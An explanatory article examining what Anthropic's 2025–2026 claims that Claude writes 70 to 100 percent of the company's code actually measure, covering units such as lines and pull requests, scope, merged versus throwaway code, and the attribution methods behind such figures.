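# What "percentage of code written by AI" measures in Anthropic's February 2026 claims

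## What Anthropic said and the terms needed to read it

On February 3, 2026, Mike Krieger of the AI company Anthropic said that Claude, the company's AI, was now writing effectively 100 percent of the code for most of Anthropic's products. Claude is a family of large language models, which are systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text, including computer code. Programmers adopted Claude early, and Anthropic's engineers use it to build the company's own software.

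Krieger's percentage is an AI-written share, meaning the part of a stated body of code that someone attributes to an AI. Software companies had been announcing such shares for a while. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a figure of about 30 percent in April 2025, and *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) compared it with Anthropic's much higher ones. People use the share to judge how much faster engineers work with AI and how close an AI company is to having AI do its research.

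### Krieger's sentence and the headlines

Krieger co-founded Instagram and leads Anthropic Labs, a group that runs short product experiments. (Several outlets call Krieger chief product officer; both titles appear on Cisco's web page for the session, *Enterprise & AI*.) Krieger spoke onstage at the Cisco AI Summit with Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel. ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself* contains the key quotation, "Right now for most products at Anthropic it's effectively 100% just Claude writing". Immediately afterwards, Krieger mentioned the "scaffolds" that the company had built around Claude "to let us trust it". Judging by the rest of the conversation, one of these is a second Claude that checks the first one's work. Krieger described submitting code and getting back a list of security holes and suggested rewrites from a Claude instructed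 to be "a super tough grader".

The scope of a percentage is the body of code it refers to, and here the scope is "most products at Anthropic". That excludes some products, as well as any code Anthropic writes that isn't part of a product, such as software for training models or running experiments. "Effectively" allows for an occasional line typed by a person.

Krieger was less precise elsewhere in the same conversation. The Mainstream's *Anthropic moves close to full AI written code* quotes him as saying that "Claude products and Claude code are being entirely written by Claude", without the word "most". He could have meant Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, or any code related to Claude, and because he was speaking, the capitalization in the quote doesn't show which. Singh (2026), in *'Claude Writing Claude'*, an article for the Indian site TechStory, chose the broader reading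 and wrote "Claude products and core code". The slogan in Singh's title is even less precise, because neither people nor Claude write a language model line by line. A training process sets the model's billions of internal numbers, and the code in question is the software around that process and the applications that people use.

Krieger did some of the widening himself, and the press did the rest. Singh's headline, six days after the summit, was "The Code of Anthropic is Now Nearly 100% AI-Generated". The Mainstream reported that Claude was writing nearly 100 percent of the company's "internal code", and The Hans India's *As AI Writes Anthropic's Code, Engineers Redefine Their Role* put it at almost 100 percent of the "internal codebase". All three writers softened the number, from "effectively" to "nearly" or "almost", and dropped the words that limited what it was a percentage of. Their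 versions look more careful than the original but claim much more. Two of them also added "internal", which is odd because products are the part of a company's software that goes to customers. Cisco, the host, gave no percentage. Its *Newsroom post-event recap* says only that coding is "becoming more AI-driven" and that people are moving toward product vision, architecture and decisions.

According to Singh, Krieger also said on stage that Anthropic's teams often produce pull requests several thousand lines long, and that these contain working product code, not drafts.

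### How code gets from a request to a product

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses Claude, gives an example of the kind of task a new employee gets. A manager passes on a customer's complaint: "The export button isn't working, please fix it."

The product's code sits in a codebase, a shared collection of text files. A line is one row of text in a file, often a single instruction. To fix the button, an engineer finds the faulty lines, deletes a few and types some new ones. The engineer then runs the program to see whether the button works, and runs the tests, small programs that check whether the product still behaves as it should.

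When the fix works, the engineer saves it as a commit, a recorded set of changes with a named author. One or more commits then go into a pull request (PR), a proposal to add the changes to the shared codebase. A colleague reviews the PR and either asks for corrections or approves it. After approval, the changes are merged into the shared codebase, and the code is then called merged code. Plenty of code is never merged, because people also write scripts and experiments that they run once and throw away. Some time after merging, the company ships a new version of the product in which the customer's button works.

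Until about 2025, AI entered this process at only one point, when an engineer asked a chatbot for a snippet and copied the answer into a text editor. A coding agent takes over much more of the process. It is an AI system that edits files, runs programs and tests, and continues until the task is done. Anthropic launched its own, Claude Code, in February 2025. Given the complaint about the button, the agent searches the codebase for the relevant files, changes them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. It can then write up the commit and open the pull request. In the talk *How Anthropic Builds*, Krieger (2026) stressed that an agent that can run programs can look for another route when one of its tools fails. Krieger's example was a weekend's work on porting a program (rewriting it for a different language or system). Claude repeatedly converted, checked and compared, rather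 than translating the program in one go.

Agents now review code too. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before anything merges. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and runs its team, has described a more elaborate setup in which several copies of Claude with different personas review a pull request together. Fortune (2026), reporting on Cherny's account, noted that a human still approves the changes.

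Merging can then be very quick. Gustav Söderström, co-chief executive of Spotify, told investors in February 2026 that engineers there use their phones on the way to work to ask Claude Code for a bug fix or a new feature, and merge the finished result before they reach the office (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution*). Merging can also be a bottleneck. Some months before the Cisco summit, Krieger said on the *Mike Krieger* episode of Lenny's Podcast that pull requests had increased so much that Anthropic had to redesign its merge queue, the line in which approved changes wait to join the codebase.

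Counting lines, commits or pull requests can give very different pictures of the same work. In a December 2025 post, which Willison (2025) reproduced on a programming blog, Cherny reported merging 259 pull requests in thirty days. They contained 497 commits, which added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, and Cherny said Claude Code had written every line. Each pull request averaged just under two commits and about 150 added lines. The total is 40,000 lines if one counts only additions, or 2,000 if one subtracts deletions. A pull request of 3,000 lines, roughly the size Krieger was talking about, would be about twenty times Cherny's average.

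The percentage of code written by AI can change a lot depending on the unit counted. Suppose a team merges ten pull requests in a week. Claude writes one pull request with 3,000 lines, and people write the other nine, with 50 lines each. Claude's share is 10 percent of the pull requests but 87 percent of the lines. Two figures given on Lenny's Podcast could both be right because they use different units. The host, Lenny Rachitsky, spoke of roughly 90 percent of Anthropic's code, while Krieger said that Claude Code generated over half of Anthropic's pull requests, then revised this to probably over 70 percent.

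The unit matters unless the figure is exactly 100 percent, in which case all of the lines are also all of the commits and all of the pull requests. Cherny's claim about his own code is therefore the easiest of these statements to interpret. Any lower figure also requires an attribution rule for deciding whether a line counts as Claude's or the engineer's when Claude drafts it and the engineer changes it.

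### The earlier statements

People at Anthropic had been giving figures for Claude's share of the code for almost a year before the summit. The first was a forecast by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, which appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' official transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). The best source for Amodei's remarks in autumn 2025 is *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research that quotes them at length to dispute them.

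| Date | Speaker | Scope | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 10, 2025 | Dario Amodei | "the code", no company named | 90 percent "in three to six months"; in twelve, "may be" essentially all | Council on Foreign Relations |
| September 2025 | Dario Amodei | Code written at Anthropic | "70, 80, 90%" | Redwood Research |
| October 2025 | Dario Amodei | Anthropic and some companies it works with; after a question, "many teams" | That AI writes 90 percent is "absolutely true"; then "on many teams", "not uniformly" | Redwood Research |
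| January 2026 | Boris Cherny | Cherny's own code; the rest of the company | 100 percent; "pretty much 100%" | Nolan |
| January 29, 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | The whole company; Claude Code | 70 to 90 percent; about 90 percent | Nolan |
| February 3, 2026 | Mike Krieger | "most products at Anthropic" | "effectively 100%" | ITPro |

In March 2025, Amodei said "I think we'll be there" about AI writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months, but said only that "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it in twelve months. It was unclear whether "the code" meant Anthropic's, the industry's, or everybody's, and people still disagree about whether the forecast came true. In the next sentence, Amodei listed what programmers would still have to do: specify what the app was for, settle the overall design, make the new code work with existing code, and use common sense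 about whether a design was secure. Very little of this appeared in retellings. A year later, ITPro wrote that Amodei had "claimed AI would be writing 90% of code within just six months".

By September Amodei was speaking about Anthropic specifically, and the figure had become "70, 80, 90%", which may have been a range or just a manner of speaking. Amodei added that people thought the forecast had failed because "we didn't fire 90% of the engineers".

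The October exchange took place at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, where its chief executive, Marc Benioff, interviewed Amodei. Amodei brought up the forecast and said that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it works with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all code at Anthropic, and Amodei immediately narrowed the claim, saying it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* changes "many teams" to "most teams" in its text and leaves the qualifier out of its headline. Krieger's qualifier, "most products", was similarly lost in retellings four months later.

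Cherny told the American broadcaster NPR that "most code is written by Claude Code" but declined to give a percentage, according to a story Michigan Public (2025) carried on October 21.

Cherny was more forthcoming three months later, in a January reply on X to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He wrote mainly about his own work, saying that AI had written 100 percent of his code for more than two months, that he had not made even small edits by hand, and that he had 49 pull requests in the previous two days. Cherny created Claude Code, and few engineers are likely to be as practiced with it, so his own figures are a poor guide to how others work. But he also made a much bigger claim, that the figure for the rest of the company was "pretty much 100%".

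Nolan's January article gives this figure near the top. Further down, it reports that an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70 to 90 percent and the share for Claude Code at about 90 percent. The two company-wide figures came from the same week, but the bottom of the spokesperson's range is nearly 30 points below "pretty much 100%." The spokesperson's figure deserves more weight as a statement by Anthropic because it was the company's answer to a reporter, while Cherny's was a reply on social media. It is still imprecise, since the range spans 20 points.

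Krieger spoke five days after that article came out, and his "effectively 100%" was higher than the recent official company-wide range. Readers of the February headlines could easily have thought that the company-wide figure had risen from 90 percent in the autumn to 100 percent by the winter. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because the range covers the whole company and Krieger was describing most of its products. The Claude Code figure is harder to reconcile with his claim. The spokesperson had just put Claude Code, an Anthropic product, at about 90 percent. Either Krieger did not count it among "most products", or he was using "effectively 100%" loosely enough to include 90 percent.

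Anthropic does not seem to have replaced the range after the summit. On February 13, ten days after Krieger's appearance, Nolan's second article repeated the company-wide range of 70 to 90 percent, which it said Anthropic had "previously told Fortune". The article also repeated the 90 percent figure for Claude Code, but this time Nolan attributed it to Cherny. The company-wide figure that Anthropic itself published in June, more than 80 percent of merged code, also falls short of "effectively 100%".

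## Which code is counted

An AI-written share is a fraction:

AI-written share = code attributed to the AI ÷ all the code counted

Anthropic's figures are hard to interpret in large part because its executives have rarely explained what the denominator includes. Anyone who calculates the share has to choose a unit, such as lines, commits or pull requests, and a scope, from one engineer's code to the whole company's. They can count only merged code, or also include scripts and experiments that people run and throw away. They can count the code added in a recent period, such as a month, or all existing code.

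### An invented example

In this invented example, a company has five codebases. Four are products, and in one month Claude writes all of the 10,000 lines merged into each, for a total of 40,000 lines in 400 pull requests. The fifth is infrastructure, the shared software that the products run on. Engineers write 10,000 lines for it by hand that month and merge them in 250 pull requests. Claude also writes 75,000 lines of scripts that month, for jobs like sorting data or trying out an idea, and nobody merges them.

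| What someone counts | Claude's | Total | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lines in the four products | 40,000 | 40,000 | 100% |
| Merged lines in all five codebases | 40,000 | 50,000 | 80% |
| Pull requests in all five codebases | 400 | 650 | 62% |
| All lines, including unmerged scripts | 115,000 | 125,000 | 92% |

An executive at this company could say that Claude writes 100 percent of the code for most products, which would be an understatement because it does so for all four. A colleague who counted the month's pull requests would get 62 percent. That figure is the lowest because the infrastructure engineers split their work into smaller pull requests, which average 40 lines, while Claude's average 100.

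The table leaves out older code. If the five codebases already held 450,000 lines that people had typed, Claude's share of all the code in them at the end of the month would be 8 percent.

The best denominator depends on what the reader wants to know. Merged lines are reasonable for measuring whether engineers still type the software that customers use. They are worse for measuring how much of the coding in AI research Claude does, because researchers write a lot of code that they use for one experiment and never merge.

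### Merged code and throwaway code

Ryan Greenblatt, whose Redwood Research post disputed Amodei's October 2025 statement, estimated that AI was writing about 50 percent of merged lines averaged across Anthropic, and around 90 percent on a minority of teams. He thought the company-wide share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50 if one counted all code that was at all useful, including scripts that someone ran once.

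These estimates come from one outsider and rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, which nobody else can check. Greenblatt's other sources were Amodei's public remarks and an Anthropic employee's claim at The Curve, an AI conference, that the figure was 90 percent, which Greenblatt concluded was wrong. The estimates have a clear definition, which Amodei's remarks lacked. "Merged" meant merged into a codebase that other employees might use or that the company might deploy.

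A realistic amount of throwaway code could produce a gap this big. Suppose Claude wrote 50 of every 100 merged lines, plus all of the throwaway code. Then 67 lines of throwaway code would raise its share to 70 percent, the midpoint between Greenblatt's two numbers, and 400 lines would raise it to 90 percent. Anthropic's staff would therefore have to run between two-thirds of a line and four lines of throwaway code for each line they merged, or more if people wrote some of the throwaway code. That is plausible at a company that runs experiments constantly, but the range is wide, and Greenblatt warned that the broader share was hard to measure and could depend heavily on what was included.

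Even a count of "everything" has to exclude some code. Anthropic trains Claude partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a score for each attempt. When the tasks involve programming, the model produces huge amounts of code that no engineer uses. Counting it would push the AI-written share close to 100 percent at any company that trains models this way, even if its engineers wrote all of their software themselves. Greenblatt excluded this code, along with synthetic data (material that AI generates for training other AI), and counted only the kind of work that human employees sometimes do or might otherwise have done.

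That rule still leaves hard cases, such as environments for reinforcement learning, meaning the tasks and the programs that score them. Greenblatt counts the code if Claude builds an environment that an employee might plausibly have built, but not if Claude automatically generates thousands of variations, which he treats as synthetic data. He suggested that the simplest solution is to exclude the teams that do this work and look only at merged code from other teams.

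Eight months later, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. According to a footnote, this figure counts lines merged to production, while public estimates by Anthropic's leaders that Claude writes "90% or more" of the code also included scripts and experimental code.

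So Greenblatt had been roughly right about how one could get to 90 percent. The explanation would have been more useful in October, when Amodei narrowed his 90 percent claim to "many teams" without mentioning scripts.

Anthropic's two figures are consistent. If Claude wrote 80 of every 100 merged lines, another 100 lines of throwaway code, all written by Claude, would bring its share of all 200 lines to 90 percent. The merged figure may also be somewhat low, since Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines.

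Greenblatt's 50 percent and Anthropic's 80 percent don't quite measure the same thing, so they are an imperfect guide to how much the share rose between October and May. Greenblatt included tools that only employees use. Anthropic's count may omit some of those tools, because "production" usually means software in live operation, though the main text of its article refers to code merged into its codebase, which sounds broader than the footnote. Greenblatt's figure is also an informed guess, while Anthropic's comes from company records. Some rise is still very likely, because the share was close to zero in early 2025.

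Greenblatt also estimated how late Amodei's forecast would be. He expected AI to be writing 90 percent of Anthropic's code, on a reasonable definition, nine to fifteen months after March 2025, between December 2025 and June 2026. The May figure falls near the end of that window, but "more than 80%" is too vague to tell whether Claude had reached 90 percent.

### One engineer, one product, one company

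Cherny's 100 percent figure covered only his own work, and it seems to have remained accurate. When the technology newsletter Platformer interviewed him later in 2026, he had not written a line of code himself in more than six months.

The usual figure for Claude Code, the product Cherny's team makes, is lower, at about 90 percent. In *Engineering at AI Speed*, a talk at a 2025 software conference in San Francisco, Adam Wolff described a team that used its own tools to ship 90 percent of its production code. In January 2026, Anthropic's spokesperson also put Claude Code at about 90 percent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code*, an October 2026 report on the team's code reviews, put Claude's share at roughly 90 percent.

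It is a bit odd that this number stayed the same for about a year while Anthropic released increasingly strong models. The remaining tenth may be largely lines that nobody would credit to Claude, such as auto-generated code, or people may be repeating a round number they haven't recalculated. Both could be true, and readers can't tell from a single percentage published without a method.

Averages can also hide large differences between teams. Under Greenblatt's October estimates, if the teams at 90 percent were merging a quarter of Anthropic's lines, everyone else would have to average about 37 percent for the company to average 50 percent. An employee on a heavy-use team could honestly report that Claude wrote nearly all the code, and a colleague elsewhere that people still wrote most of it. This may be part of why Greenblatt and the employee at The Curve disagreed so much.

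A company-wide share of lines also gives more weight to teams that merge more lines. If the teams that rely most on Claude merge the most, which seems likely, the company-wide figure will be higher than the share on a typical team.

The scope can even be worldwide. ZenML's *Building Claude Code*, a software vendor's summary of a talk by Cherny, credits the tool with 4 percent of public commits globally. The summary is secondhand and gets Cherny's name wrong, so the number deserves some caution. It is compatible with a figure of 90 percent for one product's code, because the two percentages cover different sets of code.

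### New code and existing code

Saying that Claude "writes" 80 percent of a company's code refers to the code the company is adding now, while saying that Claude "wrote" 80 percent refers to all the code the company has. Anthropic's June figure is the first kind, a share of the code the company was merging as of May 2026. Press reports often blur the two. For example, when ITPro reported that 30 percent of Microsoft's code "was AI-generated", a reader would probably picture 30 percent of everything in Microsoft's codebases.

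The two shares can differ greatly at first. In the invented company, Claude wrote 80 percent of the month's merged lines but only 8 percent of all lines in the five codebases. If the company continued at the same rate and deleted nothing, Claude's share of the total would reach 46 percent after a year.

Deletion can more quickly close the gap between AI's share of new code and its share of existing code. In the month of work that Cherny described in December 2025, Claude Code added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, so the codebase barely grew even though a lot of it was replaced. Claude's share of the total would have risen quickly if the removed lines were mostly old ones that people had typed, but hardly at all if Claude was mostly rewriting its own recent work. According to ZenML, Cherny's team rewrites the entire Claude Code codebase every few months. For a product like that, counting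 new code or existing code gives much the same result.

The difference between new and existing code matters more for Anthropic as a whole, which has been accumulating code since 2021. But the old code is probably becoming a small part of the total. Anthropic reported that lines merged per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that pace, one quarter adds as much code per engineer as two years used to. The number of engineers has presumably grown as well. So a claim about existing code that would have been badly wrong in mid-2025 might be roughly right by late 2026, even if the person making it never considered the difference.

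### How Claude's habits move the count

The denominator isn't a fixed pile of work that people and Claude divide between them. When Claude writes more code, the total grows too.

A rough calculation from Anthropic's own numbers shows that Claude's share of merged code could go from almost nothing to 80 percent without people typing much less code than they used to. Suppose a typical engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and wrote nearly all of them. Eight times that is 800 lines. If Claude writes 80 percent of the 800, the other 160 lines are still more than the engineer merged before. If Claude writes 90 percent, 80 lines are left. The real number of hand-typed lines is probably lower, because some of the remaining lines are auto-generated. The calculation also applies a company-wide share to a typical engineer.

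Some of the additional code is for work that people would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers and found that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude was on tasks nobody would have done without it. These included exploratory work and nice-to-have tools such as interactive data dashboards. If 27 percent of Claude's lines also came from such tasks, excluding those lines from a month in which Claude wrote 80 of every 100 would remove more than a fifth of all the code but lower Claude's share only to 74 percent.

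Greenblatt thought the extra code should count as long as it was the sort of thing people might have written, and gave the example of web pages for viewing experiment results. This seems fair for a measure of who writes the code, but it means Claude's share can rise because a team has built more dashboards.

Tests can have the same effect, since engineers merge them along with product code. If Claude wrote one line of tests for every line of product code it wrote in the invented company, its merged lines would rise from 40,000 to 80,000 and its share from 80 to 89 percent, even though the products would have no new features.

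Anthropic has been running far more tests. *Agentic coding is straining CI*, a September 2026 Anthropic engineering post, reports that continuous integration (CI) jobs, which automatically build and test each proposed change, increased 25-fold over six months. The number of jobs depends on how many changes people and agents propose as well as how many tests each change triggers, so the amount of test code could have grown much less than 25-fold.

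Claude can also write more code than a task needs. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of building a new system for storing its code. Anthropic had copies of Claude look for flaws in the work, and engineers then had to steer Claude away from over-engineering parts of the system to guard against hypothetical problems. Otherwise, the unnecessary lines would have raised Claude's share just as much as useful ones.

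The number of changes has grown even more than the number of lines per engineer. In the October 2026 post that Willison was discussing, Anthropic (2026) reported an average of about 2,500 merged changes per day in May and over 30,000 per day as of September. Willison describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 changes on weekdays in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9. The comparison slightly overstates the growth, because it sets an average for May against what looks like the best day in September, but even 17,000 would be almost seven times the May average.

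Merge counts don't show whether Claude was writing that much more code or submitting it in smaller pieces. If Claude split each of its 400 pull requests in the invented example into ten without changing any code, its share of pull requests would rise from 62 percent to 94 percent (4,000 of 4,250).

The unit being counted also changed that summer. Anthropic introduced a code review tool called Antique, in which engineers and agents submit "change requests" instead of pull requests. According to Willison, change requests first appeared on the chart in late May, overtook pull requests in mid-June and had almost completely replaced them by mid-July. Claude's share of pull requests in August would therefore cover only the few changes still submitted under the old system, making it a poor comparison with the "over 70 percent" that Krieger gave on Lenny's Podcast.

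Anthropic expects the growth to continue and calls the latent demand for merging code "practically infinite". If that's right, Claude's share will approach 100 percent almost regardless of what people do. Suppose Claude writes 80 of every 100 merged lines. If its output grows tenfold and people keep doing everything they did before, including writing their 20 lines, its share rises to about 98 percent.

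### What Krieger's sentence leaves open

Krieger's statement, as ITPro quoted it, was "Right now for most products at Anthropic it's effectively 100% just Claude writing".

Krieger gave no unit for "effectively 100%", and the word "effectively" is loose enough that the unit matters. Claude could write 99 percent of a product's lines while people still wrote a fifth of its pull requests, if each of those was a one-line correction to a setting or a piece of text. Krieger would probably still call that "effectively 100%".

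The biggest gap in the claim is its scope. Krieger didn't name the products, and "most products" counts a small prototype from his Labs group the same as the main Claude app. If Claude wrote all of four small products and half of one very large one, "most products" would be accurate, but Claude's share of all product code could be little more than half. Claude Code, at roughly 90 percent, still didn't fit the claim eight months later.

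Krieger also didn't say he meant merged code, although that is the natural reading of a claim about products. Anthropic's June explanation of its leaders' "90% or more" doesn't fit his figure well, because a script that someone runs once and deletes isn't part of a product.

The wording is clearer about whether the claim covers new or existing code. "Right now" and "writing" both point to the code that Anthropic was adding at the time, and nothing in the sentence implies that Claude had written the older code those products still ran on. Krieger didn't say whether "right now" meant that week or the past several months.

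## How a line is attributed to Claude

The numerator, the amount of code attributed to the AI, depends on the rule for attributing lines. An engineer might ask Claude for a function, change two lines, ask for another version, paste in something from an older file and commit the result. The file doesn't record where each line came from, so someone has to reconstruct it. They can read the note that the agent leaves on a commit, match logs of the agent's edits with the merged code, count the suggestions people accepted, guess from the style of the code, or ask the engineer.

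### Notes on commits

By default, Claude Code adds a note to the message of each commit it makes, naming a Claude model as co-author. Counting these notes takes little effort, and anyone can do it for public code.

A note covers a whole commit, so it looks the same whether Claude wrote 3 lines of a 200-line commit or all 200. Tools also differ in whom they list as the author. Claude Code's notes make Claude the co-author and leave the engineer as author. GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, has a cloud-based agent called Copilot. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), Copilot is the author of its commits and the person who set the task is the co-author. Counting only authors would therefore include Copilot's commits and miss Claude Code's.

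Missing notes are the bigger problem. Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* describes an option for changing the note, and people who want to be the sole author of their commits can remove the note. It can also disappear when a team combines several commits into one before merging.

A commit can also credit an AI tool that wasn't used. TechRadar's *that is unacceptable in a professional development workflow* describes complaints about VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, which began crediting Copilot as co-author on commits by people who had not used it, including some who had turned off its chat features. Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119.

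Counts of public notes vary a lot. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk looked at fifteen large open-source projects in the first half of 2026 and found declared AI involvement in under 1 percent of commits. The blog post *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found 4.13 percent over the same six months, using 5,682 repositories and four kinds of signal instead of two. The monthly rate in those repositories rose from 0.48 percent in August 2025 to 5.32 percent in July 2026. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents, found public signs of an agent on 17.8 percent of 1,990 recent pull requests.

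Some of the spread probably reflects real differences in AI use, since maintainers of software that thousands of other programs depend on may be slower to adopt it. But O'Grady presented his figure as a minimum, and the others are mostly best read the same way. An older method has the same limitation. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) searched public files for comments crediting one of four AI tools and found 82,413 files, which it said were likely a fraction of the total.

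Notes could work much better inside a company, where administrators can set Claude Code's settings for all staff and prevent individuals from overriding them. An employer could use this to keep the note on every commit Claude makes, although it would still be counting commits rather than lines.

### Matching Claude's edits with merged lines

To count lines, one needs a record of what the agent did. Anthropic offers business customers a dashboard that uses such records, and Anthropic's documentation for it is the most detailed public account of how the company attributes a line to Claude. When someone merges a pull request, the software does the following:

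1. It extracts the lines that the pull request added.
2. It looks for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files, from 21 days before the merge to 2 days after.
3. It removes trivial differences by trimming spaces, standardizing quotation marks and putting everything in lowercase.
4. It compares the added lines with Claude's output, using "multiple strategies" that the documentation doesn't describe.
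5. It totals the AI-assisted lines and all the lines.

Deletions don't count. The 38,000 lines that Claude Code removed for Cherny in a month would not appear anywhere in this calculation.

The software skips files it classifies as auto-generated, including build output, test snapshots and lock files (lists of the exact versions of other software that a program needs). It also skips any line longer than 1,000 characters. When it adds up Claude's lines, it leaves out blank lines, lines with only brackets or trivial punctuation, and lines of three characters or fewer.

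The software does not attribute code to Claude Code if developers have substantially rewritten it, "with more than 20% difference". The documentation doesn't specify whether that means 20 percent of a line, a function or a file. Suppose Claude writes a function of 20 lines, each 40 characters long, and an engineer changes 10 characters in one of them. That changes 25 percent of the line but about 1 percent of the function. The software would attribute 19 lines to Claude if it compares single lines, and all 20 if it compares functions.

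This method mostly errs by undercounting Claude's work. Anthropic calls the metrics "deliberately conservative" and says it counts only code that it has high confidence Claude Code helped write. Code that a team merges a month after Claude writes it is not attributed to Claude. The dashboard also leaves out work done through Anthropic's API (the paid connection that lets other software use Claude) and code that companies host outside github.com.

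The software may also count an engineer's lines as Claude's. If both write a common line such as "return result" in the same file, the software has no obvious way to tell who wrote which. This probably adds only a little to Claude's total, but Anthropic hasn't published error rates for overcounting or undercounting.

The dashboard also counts pull requests, but by a much looser standard. It counts a merged pull request as "with" Claude Code if Claude Code helped write at least one line of it. If Claude added a single line to every pull request a team merged, the team would score 100 percent on pull requests and almost nothing on lines.

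### Accepted suggestions

The dashboard also shows a simpler number, the lines of Claude's code that users accepted while working. It excludes rejected suggestions but doesn't subtract lines deleted later. Customers who use Claude Code through the API get only this number, because the matching isn't available to them.

Swarmia's *Claude Code activity breakdown*, a help page from a company that sells tools for measuring engineering teams, notes that an engineer could accept 200 lines while creating a 10-line pull request. Dividing accepted lines by merged lines would then give an AI-written share of 2,000 percent. Agents probably inflate the figure further, because they often write code, run the tests and then replace what they wrote. Accepted lines are a reasonable measure of how much people use the tool, but they don't reliably show who wrote the finished code.

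### Detecting AI from the code itself

Researchers who have no access to logs or notes can train software to recognize AI-written code. The best-known attempt is by Daniotti et al. (2026), who published it in the journal *Science* in January. They estimated that AI was writing about 29 percent of Python functions by US developers on GitHub at the end of 2024. (Python is a popular programming language, and a function is a self-contained block of code that does one job.)

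To train the detector, the researchers needed functions they knew were written by a human or by AI. The human examples were mainly code from 2018, before capable AI models existed, plus some later code because programming styles change. For the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. The human and AI functions therefore did similar jobs, so the detector had to learn differences in style. The researchers then ran it on 5 million functions from 2019 to 2024.

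On functions it had not seen in training, the detector scored 0.96 on a standard measure called the area under the ROC curve. If one picks an AI-written function and a human-written one at random, it rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI about 96 percent of the time. That's very good, but small errors matter when someone turns the results into a percentage. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of AI functions and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones. Where AI really writes a share *p* of the functions, it will report

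reported share = 0.95 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*)

A detector like this would measure a true share of 27 percent as about 29 percent, which is a small error. But it would measure a true share of zero as 5 percent and a true share of 100 percent as 95 percent. Without a correction for these errors, it could never confirm a claim like Krieger's, even if the claim were exactly right.

This detector was also somewhat less accurate on code from models released after the researchers finished collecting data, although retraining it on newer code helped. It assigns one label to each function, so a function that Claude drafted and an engineer half rewrote is counted as either AI-written or human-written.

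### Asking the engineer

Asking people to estimate Claude's share of their code takes almost no effort, and their estimates can account for things that software misses, but this method's errors are the hardest to predict. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) reported that in a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they used AI, although they had expected it to make them faster. That was a misjudgment about speed, but there's no particular reason to think people are better at judging what share of their lines came from Claude.

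People's estimates of how much of their own code they typed are more believable when the answer is zero or 100 percent, because people can remember whether they have typed any code lately. An Anthropic employee quoted in the company's June 2026 article said it had been about five months "since I last wrote any code myself", which is much more believable than a claim to have typed 15 percent of it. Cherny's statements about his own work are believable for the same reason. A statement about most of a company's products is mainly about colleagues' work, which is harder to know.

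### What Anthropic has said about its own method

According to Michigan Public, Cherny, who heads the team that makes Claude Code, declined to give NPR a percentage in October 2025, saying "We're still working on the science" needed to make the number precise. Amodei, however, made his 90 percent claim at Dreamforce that same month. He may have had a rough internal count, which can be good enough to tell 90 percent from 50.

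Anthropic had released the dashboard metrics by the end of January 2026. Its announcement, *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, says that contribution data had helped the company quantify Claude Code's effect on its own work, and that "Across teams, 70–90% of code" was being written with the tool's assistance. Anthropic's spokesperson gave *Fortune* the same range that month. "Across teams" suggests that the range may describe differences between teams, with some at 70 percent and others at 90, rather than uncertainty about the company's average. Saying that code was written with Claude Code's assistance is also a weaker claim than saying that Claude wrote it.

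The announcement is the closest public link between Anthropic's figures about itself and the matching rules in its product. It doesn't include the method behind the 70 to 90 percent figure, and nothing else Anthropic has published shows that it uses those rules to calculate its own figures. Krieger gave no method on stage.

The June article, which gives the figure of more than 80 percent of merged lines, mentions "our attribution pipeline" but doesn't describe it. The pipeline may differ from the dashboard, because the dashboard is supposed to exclude auto-generated files from the analysis, while Anthropic says the June count includes auto-generated code among the lines not attributed to Claude. The company may use the same matching with different exclusions, the exclusions may miss some files, or the whole system may be different.

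Anthropic gives two reasons for calling the June figure conservative. Its pipeline has gaps and misses some lines that Claude wrote. And some of the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude are auto-generated code or other material that people didn't write by hand either.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a company merges 100 lines:

| Where the lines came from | Lines | Attributed to Claude |
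|---|---|---|
| Claude, with a record of the edit | 80 | Yes |
| Claude, but the pipeline missed them | 7 | No |
| Conventional tools (auto-generated) | 5 | No |
| People | 8 | No |

The company would report 80 percent. But Claude actually wrote 87 of the 95 lines written by people or Claude, which is 92 percent.

Anthropic doesn't mention anything that might make its figure too high, but people rewriting Claude's code could. Suppose people had rewritten 10 of the 80 lines so thoroughly that they should count as human work, and the pipeline still credited them to Claude. Claude's share would then be 77 out of 95, or 81 percent, close to the starting figure. Outsiders can't tell whether the pipeline has something like the dashboard's 20 percent rule, which would already have removed many such lines.

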